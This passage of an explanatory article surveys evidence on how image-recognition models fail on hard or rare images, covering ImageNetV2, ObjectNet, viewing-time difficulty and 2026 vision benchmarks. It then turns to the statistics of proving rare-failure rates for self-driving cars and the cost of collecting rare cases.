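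They then estimated how models would have scored if the new images had been as easy as the old ones. The average gap was 11.7 points before any correction, and reweighting the new images by the 40-person votes cut it to 5.7. Because even 40 votes contain some noise, they applied the jackknife, a standard method that recalculates an estimate with one observation left out at a time to see how much it depends on the sample size. This lowered the estimated gap to 4.6 points. Finally, they fitted smooth curves to the true selection frequencies and to accuracy at each frequency, allowing for noise in the votes. This left a gap of 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

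Selection frequency therefore explains about 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The rest could come from adaptive overfitting or other differences between the two sets of photographs.

The correction rules out the most alarming reading of ImageNetV2, that models lose a tenth of their accuracy on any new photographs. But it also shows that scores are sensitive to the choice of images, since a fall of about 4.5 points in selection frequency lowered the models' accuracy by about 8 points. People had voted on which images to include in both test sets, and the images a car's camera records go through no such selection.

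Wrong and incomplete labels also lower the scores. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large image model made on 20,000 ImageNet validation images whose labels experts had already checked. A panel of five reviewers decided that about 44% were not clear mistakes, because either the model was right or the image had a problematic label. In a sample of 100 apparent errors on ImageNetV2, 47 predictions were correct or had problematic labels. If about half the errors on both test sets are spurious, the true gap between the sets is smaller too. We can't just subtract this reduction from the 3.6 points, though, because images with doubtful labels tend to have low selection frequency, which Engstrom and colleagues had already corrected for.

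### Photographing objects in unusual positions

ImageNetV2 repeated ImageNet's collection method, so it kept most of that method's selection biases. Barbu and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet, a test set of 50,000 photographs of household objects in 313 categories, by paying workers to photograph objects at home instead of searching the web for images. The workers followed instructions in a phone app on which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera.

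Assigning these details breaks the usual link between an object and its surroundings. Most photographs of frying pans on the web show them the right way up in a kitchen, so a model can do well partly by recognising kitchens. In ObjectNet, the pan might be upside down on a bed. The licence forbids using the images to adjust a model, so that ObjectNet is used only for testing.

On the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the best models of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The drop shows that models do worse in conditions that ImageNet covers poorly, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail in a home. Frying pans are rarely upside down on beds, so a household robot's error rate wouldn't necessarily be 40 points higher than its ImageNet score suggests. ObjectNet also has gaps in coverage. Its objects are mostly indoor things that people can move,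 and none are very large, very small, fragile or dangerous, as Borji (2021) points out in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*.

Borji mainly objected to the scoring. Models trained on ImageNet give one name to a whole picture, which works when the picture shows a single object close up, but ObjectNet's scenes are more cluttered. If a picture labelled "banana" shows a banana next to a mug, a model that answers "mug" gets no credit, even though the mug is there.

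Borji therefore drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images from the shared categories and gave six models only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported. Their code wasn't available, so Borji also scored the full images with the same code he used for the boxes. In that fairer comparison, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher with the boxes. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

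In *ObjectNet Dataset*, an earlier version of the work, Borji (2020) estimated that even a gain of 30 points would leave a gap of at least 15. Clutter therefore explains between a quarter and two-thirds of the drop. Some of the rest is also due to the dataset rather than the models, because Borji found a few wrong labels and some objects that people could hardly recognise. Still, in a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues, people shown the cluttered scenes named about 95% of the objects.

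Whether to count the points lost to clutter depends on the purpose of the test. They are a poor measure of how well a model recognises an object that somebody has already located. But a person drew the boxes around the objects in the test, and a system in use has to find objects by itself. For a safety claim, the score on the full scene is therefore more relevant, preferably with a model designed to search scenes.

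### Measuring difficulty by viewing time

Selection frequency does not distinguish images that are hard to see from images with a doubtful label. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) proposed a cleaner measure, the minimum viewing time people need to recognise the object in an image.

Mayo and colleagues took 2,500 images from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, spread evenly over 50 household categories, and cropped each one around its object. In each trial, an image appeared on the participant's screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled pattern then replaced it to stop the participant from processing it further. Participants chose the object from a list of 50 names, with no time limit. Seven people saw each image at each of the six durations, and nobody saw the same image twice. Removing faulty images and trials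 left 200,382 judgments on 4,771 images.

An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of the viewers recognised it. Images that people recognise in a 17-millisecond flash tend to show a typical object in plain view. Those that take longer often show an object that is unusual, poorly lit or partly hidden.

Hard images were scarce in ImageNet, as expected from the annotators' vote, and about equally scarce in ObjectNet. Mayo and colleagues calculate that slightly under 90% of a model's score on either dataset comes from images that people find easy. Early results from 340 images of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, were similar.

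The ObjectNet result means that a vote on web images can't be the only cause. People who deliberately photograph an object, even at an odd angle, usually produce a picture in which others can recognise it. Part of the similarity may also come from the experiment, because Mayo and colleagues used only ObjectNet images in which the cropped object was centred and clear, which would have removed some of the hardest ones.

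Cropping also removes the clutter around an object, so the experiment measures how hard the object is to recognise but not how hard it is to find. A cyclist who is easy to recognise in a cropped picture may still be hard to find in a busy street.

Testing people online added noise, because some home monitors show an image for nearly twice the intended 17 milliseconds and people at home get distracted. To check this, Mayo and colleagues had 12 people view 200 of the images on a fast screen in a laboratory. The laboratory group's accuracy was half that of the online participants at 17 milliseconds, but almost 100% at 10 seconds, about 10 points higher than online. The overall pattern was the same, but some images in the online data are probably harder than they seem, and others easier. Each image also had only seven viewers at each duration, which adds uncertainty. If 60% of people can recognise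 an image at a given duration, there is a 29% chance that fewer than four of seven viewers will.

### How models do on the hard images

Mayo and colleagues also scored dozens of models on the same cropped images, and the table shows some of the results. "Easy" means people recognised the image at 17 milliseconds, and "hard" means they needed the 10-second display. ResNet and ViT are families of image-recognition networks, and a higher ResNet number means a larger network. SWSL is a training method that uses a very large collection of hashtagged web photographs. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images.

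| Model | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard | ObjectNet, easy | ObjectNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 49.0% | 76.1% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 64.7% | 80.3% | 27.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 93.8% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 30.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.8% | 80.7% | 96.6% | 44.9% |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 96.9% | 85.5% | 94.0% | 57.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (smaller) | 95.6% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 33.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | 98.1% | 72.3% | 97.4% | 70.1% |

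The smallest ResNet does as well as the largest on easy ImageNet images, but their scores differ by almost 24 points on hard ones. A test made up of easy images would not show this difference. The ViT scores above 96% on the easy images in both datasets but fails on more than half of the hard ObjectNet images. In the laboratory, people recognised nearly all the hard images when they had 10 seconds.

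Mayo and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on a random fifth of ImageNet. Training on the full dataset instead halved the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet on easy images, from 28.8 to 14.1 points, but widened it on hard images, from 25.3 to 37.7 points. Accuracy on hard images rose by nearly 24 points on ImageNet, whose test images resemble the training set, but by only 11 on ObjectNet.

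### CLIP as an exception

CLIP models broke this pattern most clearly. The larger CLIP model in the table scored only about 2 points lower on hard ObjectNet images than on hard ImageNet images, while the ViT scored about 36 points lower. The larger CLIP model was also more than twice as accurate as the smaller one on hard ObjectNet images. Mayo and colleagues say nobody knows why. One possible reason is that CLIP's training images included more awkward views, since they came with captions and hadn't passed a vote.

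The larger CLIP model handled a new source of photographs well, but it was not especially good with difficult images. It lost 26 to 27 points between easy and hard images in both datasets, and the ViT and SWSL models beat it on hard ImageNet images. Mayo and colleagues had adjusted every model except CLIP on ImageNet photographs of the 50 categories. This probably raised the other models' scores more on ImageNet than on ObjectNet, which would make their gaps between the two datasets look larger.

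In another experiment, CLIP was an exception in the opposite direction. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) used computer graphics to rotate 17 objects, such as a fire engine and a park bench, away from their upright position. They tested 38 networks on 27,540 of these images. Accuracy was on average 29.5 points lower than for upright objects, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points across networks. Networks trained on very large datasets mostly did best, but the CLIP models showed no such gain. Abbas and Deny note that CLIP, unlike the other networks with very large training sets, was not trained further on ImageNet's categories.

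Size alone didn't determine how well the other networks did either. The best one was trained on 300 million images and beat networks trained on 3.6 billion. Abbas and Deny think this is partly because its training included rotated and distorted copies of the images. Even this network mistook a tank seen from an unusual angle for a shield.

They also rotated the objects about all three axes and changed their size at the same time. The best network's accuracy fell to 75%, and others lost up to 78 percentage points compared with usual poses. For most networks, multiplying the accuracies for each change alone predicted the accuracy for both together. A network that is right on 90% of rotated objects and 80% of resized ones would then be right on about 72% of objects that are both. If that rule holds more widely, testing unusual conditions one at a time will overstate how safe a system is when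 those conditions occur together.

The networks did better on photographs that people took while walking around real everyday objects. Accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on average than on ImageNetV2, and four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both sets of images. Abbas and Deny suggest that people walking around an object don't see it from all the strange angles that a computer can generate.

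### What more data does for rare things

For objects that are rare rather than hard to recognise, the number of training examples matters. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often thousands of concepts occur in five large collections of captioned web images, then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its count, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by about the same factor.

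Suppose that accuracy on a concept rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in its training images, so that a rare concept with 100 images scores 30% and a common one with 100,000 scores 60%. Making the whole dataset ten times larger without changing its proportions would raise the rare concept to 40% and the common one to 70%, leaving the gap at 30 points. Raising the rare concept to 60% this way would take a dataset a thousand times the original size. In practice, the gap would start to close sooner, when the common concept reached its ceiling, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

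Udandarao and colleagues also built a test set called "Let It Wag!" from 290 concepts that were especially scarce in the web collections. Every type of model they tried did worse on it than on common concepts.

More encouragingly, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that uneven data did less harm to CLIP than to models that learn from category labels. They attribute this to CLIP's training, which matches a small batch of images with their captions at each step. Only some concepts compete at a time, so common ones have less chance to crowd out rare ones. More descriptive captions and larger datasets helped further. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because CLIP can lose less accuracy on rare concepts than other models do and still lose a lot.

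A more accurate model can also fail on images that an earlier model classified correctly. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared their first model with a more accurate one, the second corrected 209 of the first one's mistakes but made 170 apparent mistakes on images the first had got right. Nearly half of the second model's new answers were acceptable or involved a problem label, so the true number of new errors is lower. About 40% of the first model's genuine mistakes would look obviously wrong to most people, and the researchers found no statistical evidence that better models fix such mistakes first.

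### Where models stand in late 2026

Those models assign a picture to a category. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable and answer questions about pictures in words, so we can infer little about them directly from the old accuracy figures. The newer question is how reliably they do things people find easy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 simple prompts, some with images. One image prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, so the test can show whether a model that answers one version correctly also answers the others correctly.

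The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, over repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The consistent score is still more useful to someone who plans to use a model thousands of times. Among all 18 models, the share of families answered consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, even though nearly all the models could solve almost every family at least sometimes.

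Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols, perhaps because reasoning can't recover a detail the model has already misread.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions in the opposite way to ImageNet, which kept pictures that most people recognised, whether or not models did. They started from questions that were easy for people and kept only those that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted the failures to seem absurd. The results show that the best models still fail in this way on some easy questions. Because of how the questions were selected, the results don't show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, where the rate is probably lower.

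Other tests from 2026 also point to perception. *TuringSpace* (2026) had models solve interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots, and traced 57.1% of failures to misreading the screen. Looking again didn't reliably help. In one example, a model straightened a crooked photograph, checked the result and submitted it as level when it was still 3 degrees off. Among newer models, Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 of its 375 attempts and GPT-6 Astra only 97, and fewer perception errors accounted for most of the difference.

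Scores vary widely with the task. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported that the best of six models solved 10.6% of 85 visual problems, such as counting separate regions in a picture, while three people averaged 96.1%. Stronger models have come out since. In November, *HumanSightBench* (2026) reported that all eight models tested failed the same 461 of 2,876 items (16%) in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but was behind Qwen 3.8 Max in others, including colour perception.

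These tests group their questions by skill, such as counting or judging depth, rather than by how rare the pictured objects are. They provide good evidence that larger and newer models still make perceptual errors, but little evidence about whether those models recognise unusual vehicles or people in costume less often than more common examples. Testing this would require an up-to-date equivalent of "Let It Wag!", which is difficult to make for the leading models because their developers don't publish the training data, so researchers can't count how often each kind of object appears in it.

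Different models also tend to share errors of perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks and attributed 53% of them to perception. On tasks where at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models did so for the same reason. Using a second model to check the first will therefore catch fewer mistakes than it would if the two failed independently.

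## How much evidence does a claim about a rare failure need?

Models fail often enough on hard photographs for researchers to count the failures. In a car or hospital, the failures that matter most are much rarer, and researchers may see none in a test. A test with no failures limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The limit depends mainly on how many relevant cases the test contained.

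### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

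p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a test of this length would show at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what we believed about the rate before the test.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to keyhole surgery in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), using published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend a technique based on one such series.

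The rule works for subgroups too, as long as n is the size of the subgroup. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes 150 errors on a test set of 10,000 people, a few of whom use wheelchairs.

| Test result | Error rates compatible with it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 150 errors on all 10,000 people | 1.3% to 1.7% |
| No misses among 30 wheelchair users | 0% to about 10% |
| One miss among 30 wheelchair users | Above 0%, up to about 15% |
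| No misses among 300 wheelchair users | 0% to about 1% |

The overall score is precise to a fraction of a percentage point, but a detector that found all 30 wheelchair users in the test could still miss one in ten wheelchair users in general. A detector that misses one in twenty would find all 30 about a fifth of the time.

To support the claim that the detector finds at least 95% of wheelchair users, the team needs to test it on 59 of them with no misses. A detector that truly finds 98% has only a 30% chance of passing that test, so a team with a good detector would want a larger test that allows a few misses. If the team checks 20 subgroups with a separate 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 64%. Keeping that chance at 5% roughly doubles each bound, from 3/n to 6/n, so showing a miss rate below 1% takes 600 cases without a miss in each subgroup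 instead of 300.

The n in the formula counts independent cases. If 300 pictures of wheelchair users are ten video frames each of 30 people, the correct bound may be closer to 10% than to 1%. The formula also assumes that zero recorded failures means zero failures occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from the absence of reported harm. Likewise, a driving log with no near misses is not evidence that none happened if nobody would have noticed one.

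### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, they asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that automated cars do no worse:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

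Human drivers would cover that distance with about three deaths, which is the rule of three again.

This is the least driving that could be enough, because it assumes that nobody dies. If deaths do occur, the developers need to estimate their rate. When x deaths occur independently, the count varies by about √x from chance alone, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 × √x either side of it. As a share of the count, that is 1.96/√x. To know the rate to within 20%,

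1.96/√x = 0.2, so x = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths correspond to about 8.8 billion miles of driving (96 / 0.0000000109). Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are more common.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given that none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
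| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than human drivers', when it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Derek Jones, a software researcher, has called the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) replied that the RAND report is about whether a car is safe enough to allow into mass use, a decision made before anyone has 100,000 of them on the road. Jones is right that a large fleet collects evidence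 quickly, but it also exposes the public to the risk being measured.

The calculations also assume that miles are independent and that neither the car nor the conditions change. All three assumptions are usually false. If a car can't recognise a flooded underpass, many cars may fail in the same storm. Koopman (2025), an engineer who has written widely on automated-vehicle safety, pointed out in the same discussion that every software update, perhaps one a week, and every change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier miles. He added that the human rate varies a lot with circumstances, so a company can pick a flattering comparison. The human rate also changes over time, and has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Strigini agrees that the assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculations useful, because they show how much evidence a claim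 would need if every mile counted in full, and some claims don't have even that much.

### Kinds of case nobody has seen

A car also meets things that nobody thought to list, and there is a simple way to estimate how often this will happen. Alan Turing devised it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next case is of a kind not yet seen is

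N₁/N,

where N is the number of cases so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

To see why, we can set aside each of the N cases in turn and check whether any of the others is of the same kind. For N₁ of them, none is, because their kind occurred only once. If the next case comes from the same source, the probability that it is of a new kind should therefore be about N₁/N.

Suppose a team logs 500 objects that its cars found lying in the road.

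| Kinds of object | Sightings of each kind | Total sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 common kinds, such as boxes and branches | 88 on average | 440 |
| 10 kinds | 3 | 30 |
| 8 kinds | 2 | 16 |
| 14 kinds | 1 | 14 |

The chance that the next object is of a new kind is about 14/500, or 2.8%. A standard formula gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts the objects. If wet and dry cardboard boxes count as different kinds, more kinds will have been seen only once, and the estimate will rise.

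The estimate puts a rough limit on how often a car will meet a new kind of object, but it doesn't measure how often those encounters cause harm. If a car comes across an object in the road every 1,000 miles and 2.8% of those objects are of a new kind, it meets a new kind about every 36,000 miles, or some 2,600 times in the 92 million miles that human drivers cover per death. To match human drivers, it could cause at most one death in about 2,600 such encounters, even if it caused no deaths in any other way. It may meet that standard easily if it brakes for anything solid, whether or not it recognises the object, or it may fail every time it meets one particular new kind. The log would look the same in both cases. The estimate also doesn't cover failures on kinds the car has met often.

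### When fixes don't keep up

Developers usually deal with surprises by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) used two imaginary worlds to show when this fails. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so developers who test it for a billion miles see about 1,000 surprises.

| | World with 100 kinds of surprise | World with 100,000 kinds |
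|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| What a billion miles of testing finds | Every kind, about 10 times each | About 1% of the kinds |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises are left | 1.01 million |

In the second world, the developers fix about 1,000 separate problems and the car is 1% better.

The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish the two worlds if the log is long enough. With 100 kinds, almost none will have occurred only once in a billion miles, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will each be the only one of its kind, so the estimate is 99%. After only 10 million miles, the estimate would be high in either world, because the developers would have met about ten surprises, nearly all of different kinds.

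Nobody knows which world is closer to real roads, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. A heavy tail is a long tail in which the very rare kinds make up much of the total. He also assumes that each fix removes one kind of surprise, but a change that makes the car slow down for anything it can't identify might remove thousands. In a post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he accepts that grouping unusual situations into classes will help. But fixes can also introduce new faults, just as the more accurate image model that Vasudevan and colleagues studied made mistakes that the older one had avoided.

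Surprises may also come in clusters. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) warns that the same weather, date or public event could trigger one defect in many cars, with losses mounting before anyone can issue a fix. Averages over a billion miles do not show this risk.

More recently, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* called remote assistance, in which a car requests help from a person elsewhere, the "unlikely hero" of the problem. A car with remote assistance doesn't need to handle every surprise itself, but it does need to recognize each one in time.

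### Why models learn little from rare events

Rare failures are hard to measure. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that rarity also makes it hard to train a system to avoid them, even when the training data include examples.

A learning algorithm improves a model in small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples and computes which way each one would move the model's adjustable numbers. It then moves the numbers in the average direction, called the gradient. Most driving scenes are uninformative about safety, and their differing directions average out to zero. Only the few critical scenes, such as crashes and near misses, consistently move the model towards safer driving.

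A simple example shows the effect on one adjustable number. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is critical and a batch has a million scenes. Every scene moves the number up or down by one unit at random, and each of the 100 critical scenes also moves it up by one further unit. The critical scenes therefore add a signal of 100 units. The random moves mostly cancel, but a million of them typically leave a remainder of about √1,000,000, or 1,000 units. This noise is ten times the signal, so the number is nearly as likely to move the wrong way as the right way. If the algorithm used only the 100 critical scenes, the signal would still be 100 units, but the noise would be only about √100, or 10. Matching that signal-to-noise ratio with unsorted scenes would take 10 billion scenes, 10,000 times the original batch.

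Liu and Feng prove a general version. If critical events are a share ρ of the data, averaging over all the data gives a gradient with at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that ignores ordinary events. For events that occur once in a million scenes, 1/ρ is a million. The proof requires that ordinary scenes contribute nothing to the gradient on average and that the size of a scene's contribution doesn't depend on whether the scene is critical. They argue that the second condition is most plausible early in training, when the model's parameters are still close to random. Later, ordinary scenes should make smaller contributions if the model handles them well, so the true factor is probably lower than 1/ρ.

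One remedy is to train only on critical scenes, which someone must first find. Liu and Feng say crashes aren't enough, because the model also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. As alternatives, they suggest building systems that reason from ordinary experience, as people do when they learn to drive in under 100 hours, or making dangerous situations less common, for example with roadside sensors that see around corners.

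Bai, Yang and colleagues tried the first remedy in stages in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024). They discarded the obviously safe moments, trained a model to classify the rest, and then refined it on episodes that ended badly. The resulting model beat standard methods on data with more than 10,000 safe moments for every critical one. But they tested it on a simulated moon lander and walking robot, which are far simpler than driving on a street.

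Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, adds that most situations allow several acceptable ways to drive. Recordings of human drivers therefore differ even when nobody makes a mistake, which increases the noise.

### Starting from prior knowledge

The RAND calculation assumes that nothing is known about a car except its mileage. No company would put a car it knew so little about on the road, and engineers who have designed and checked a system have some reason to think it safe before it is driven.

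Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much this is worth. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises it as results come in. Because few people can defend a complete set of starting probabilities, they asked for only one main figure, the confidence θ that the car already meets its design goal. They set the goal at a fatality rate ε, 100 times lower than the human rate p. They then assumed the worst about everything else. In the worst case, if the car misses its goal, its rate is only just above p, where it is hardest to tell apart from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are

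θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)).

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which gives

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

With θ = 90%, n is 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With θ = 10%, it is 476 million.

The saving in miles depends on the evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many earlier systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults, but machine-learning systems have only a short history of this kind. The saving also disappears if people die. After 43 deaths, showing a death rate 20% below that of human drivers takes 5 billion miles with classical statistics and 79 billion with this method, even with θ = 90%.

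Medical risk estimates also depend on prior belief. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new dye for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. If doctors expect the new dye to resemble the old one, whose risk was 0.15%, the bound drops to 0.11%. Both calculations use the same patients, so the sixteenfold difference comes entirely from that expectation.

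They also show that a cautious bound can mislead, because assuming a high false-positive rate makes a real illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when they used the rule of three for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% when they used their best estimate of that rate.

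Prior knowledge can also let developers reuse evidence after a change of city or software, though that evidence counts for less. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and is about to move to another. If its developers are certain that the new city is no more dangerous, they need no further miles. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions replace only about 120 in the new ones.

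### Counting less severe events

Another way to reduce the number of miles needed is to count something more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), a safety engineer, responded to the RAND report by suggesting that crashes be counted instead. He took its graph to mean that about a million miles without a crash would be needed, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and air bags keep most crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars will have them too.

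Crashes can stand in for deaths if an automated car's crashes are about as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers, roughly one in 174 reported crashes on the RAND figures. If the automated car crashes half as often but its crashes are three times as likely to kill, it causes 50% more deaths. The ratio could well differ in rare cases. A car that handles traffic well but doesn't recognise a person lying in the road will have few crashes. Hitting that person is more likely to be fatal than an ordinary crash, because seat belts protect only the people inside the car. Proxies are therefore good evidence about everyday driving and weaker evidence about unusual failures, unless someone has checked that those failures produce minor incidents and deaths in the usual ratio.

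Companies have reported how often a human driver takes over from an automated driving system, but this is one of the worse proxies. Zhao and colleagues argue that extrapolating the trend in these takeovers is no basis for a safety claim.

### Testing the parts

Engineers can also test components separately and combine the results. Zhao and colleagues describe cars with a simple safety subsystem that stops the car if the main software fails. Such a subsystem may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, reports using probabilistic risk assessment, a method from aerospace and nuclear power, to calculate the rates of collisions too rare to appear in road tests.

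Testing a system's parts separately could take far fewer trials than testing the whole system. Suppose the main software fails once in 10,000 miles and the backup misses one in 10,000 of those failures. Together they fail once in 100 million miles. Showing that directly would take about 300 million miles without a failure, while testing the parts separately seems to need only about 30,000 trials for each part.

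Those trials must be moments when the main software has already failed, because the backup has to work then. Collecting 30,000 such moments on the road would take 300 million miles, so testing the two parts separately reduces the driving needed only if engineers can stage the failures, simulate them or assume that the two parts fail independently. One simulation method is importance sampling, which makes rare events common in the simulation and corrects for it afterwards. Assuming independence is risky, since heavy rain can blind a camera and weaken a laser scanner at the same time. If the backup is helpless in just 1% of the main software's failures, the pair fails about once in a million miles, a hundred times as often as the simple multiplication suggests.

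## What does it cost to collect the rare cases?

Rare cases are expensive to collect because somebody, or some program, has to look through a great many ordinary records to find each one. If a kind of case makes up a share p of the records, finding k examples of it takes on average

k/p records.

To find 1,000 examples of something that occurs in 0.03% of records, a team has to search about 3.3 million records on average (1,000/0.0003). Luck changes this total little, since searching 3.5 million gives a 95% chance of finding at least 1,000. Luck matters much more when the team needs only one example, which takes 3,333 records on average but about 10,000 for a 95% chance, by the rule of three.

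### Searching costs more than labelling

If looking at one record costs s and labelling one example costs L, the whole job costs

k × (s/p + L).

Searching costs more than labelling whenever p is below s/L. *BAOD* (2019), a paper on labelling with a limited budget, gives a median of 25.5 seconds to draw a box around an object using the method behind ImageNet's boxes, plus 16.8 seconds to check it. Suppose that a reviewer needs 2 seconds to decide whether a record shows the rare case, and that all this work costs $10 an hour. (These assumptions, and the prices in the rest of this example, are illustrative.) Then s/L is 2/42.3, or about one in 21, and searching costs more for any case rarer than that. For 1,000 examples at 0.03%, searching takes 1,852 hours and labelling takes less than 12.

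Software can do the first search much more cheaply. If it costs m per record, finds a share r of the true cases, and is right about a share q of the records it flags, the total becomes

k × (m/(p × r) + s/q + L).

The table assumes that the software costs a tenth of a cent per record and is right about 30% of what it flags.

| Method | Records searched | Software | Human review | Labelling | Total |
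|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People look at everything | 3.3 million | $0 | $18,519 | $118 | about $18,600 |
| Software finds 80% of true cases | 4.2 million | $4,167 | $19 | $118 | about $4,300 |
| Software finds 50% of true cases | 6.7 million | $6,667 | $19 | $118 | about $6,800 |

When software misses half the cases, the team can make up the number by searching more records, but it still won't find the kinds of case that the software can't recognise. The software therefore looks like better value than it is if the team only counts the cases it finds.

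The table also leaves out the cost of the records. If each record is a mile of driving and a mile costs $1, 3.3 million records cost $3.3 million, far more than everything else. A company whose cars are already on the road gets these records almost free, and it can look for many kinds of rare case in one search. A university laboratory usually has no such fleet.

### How Waymo searched its driving logs

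Waymo used this kind of search to build a public dataset of unusual driving situations, which Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WOD-E2E*. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, filmed by eight cameras around the car. One segment shows a flock of birds in the road, and another shows a falling scooter. Xu and colleagues give the total length as about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds add up to about 22 hours.

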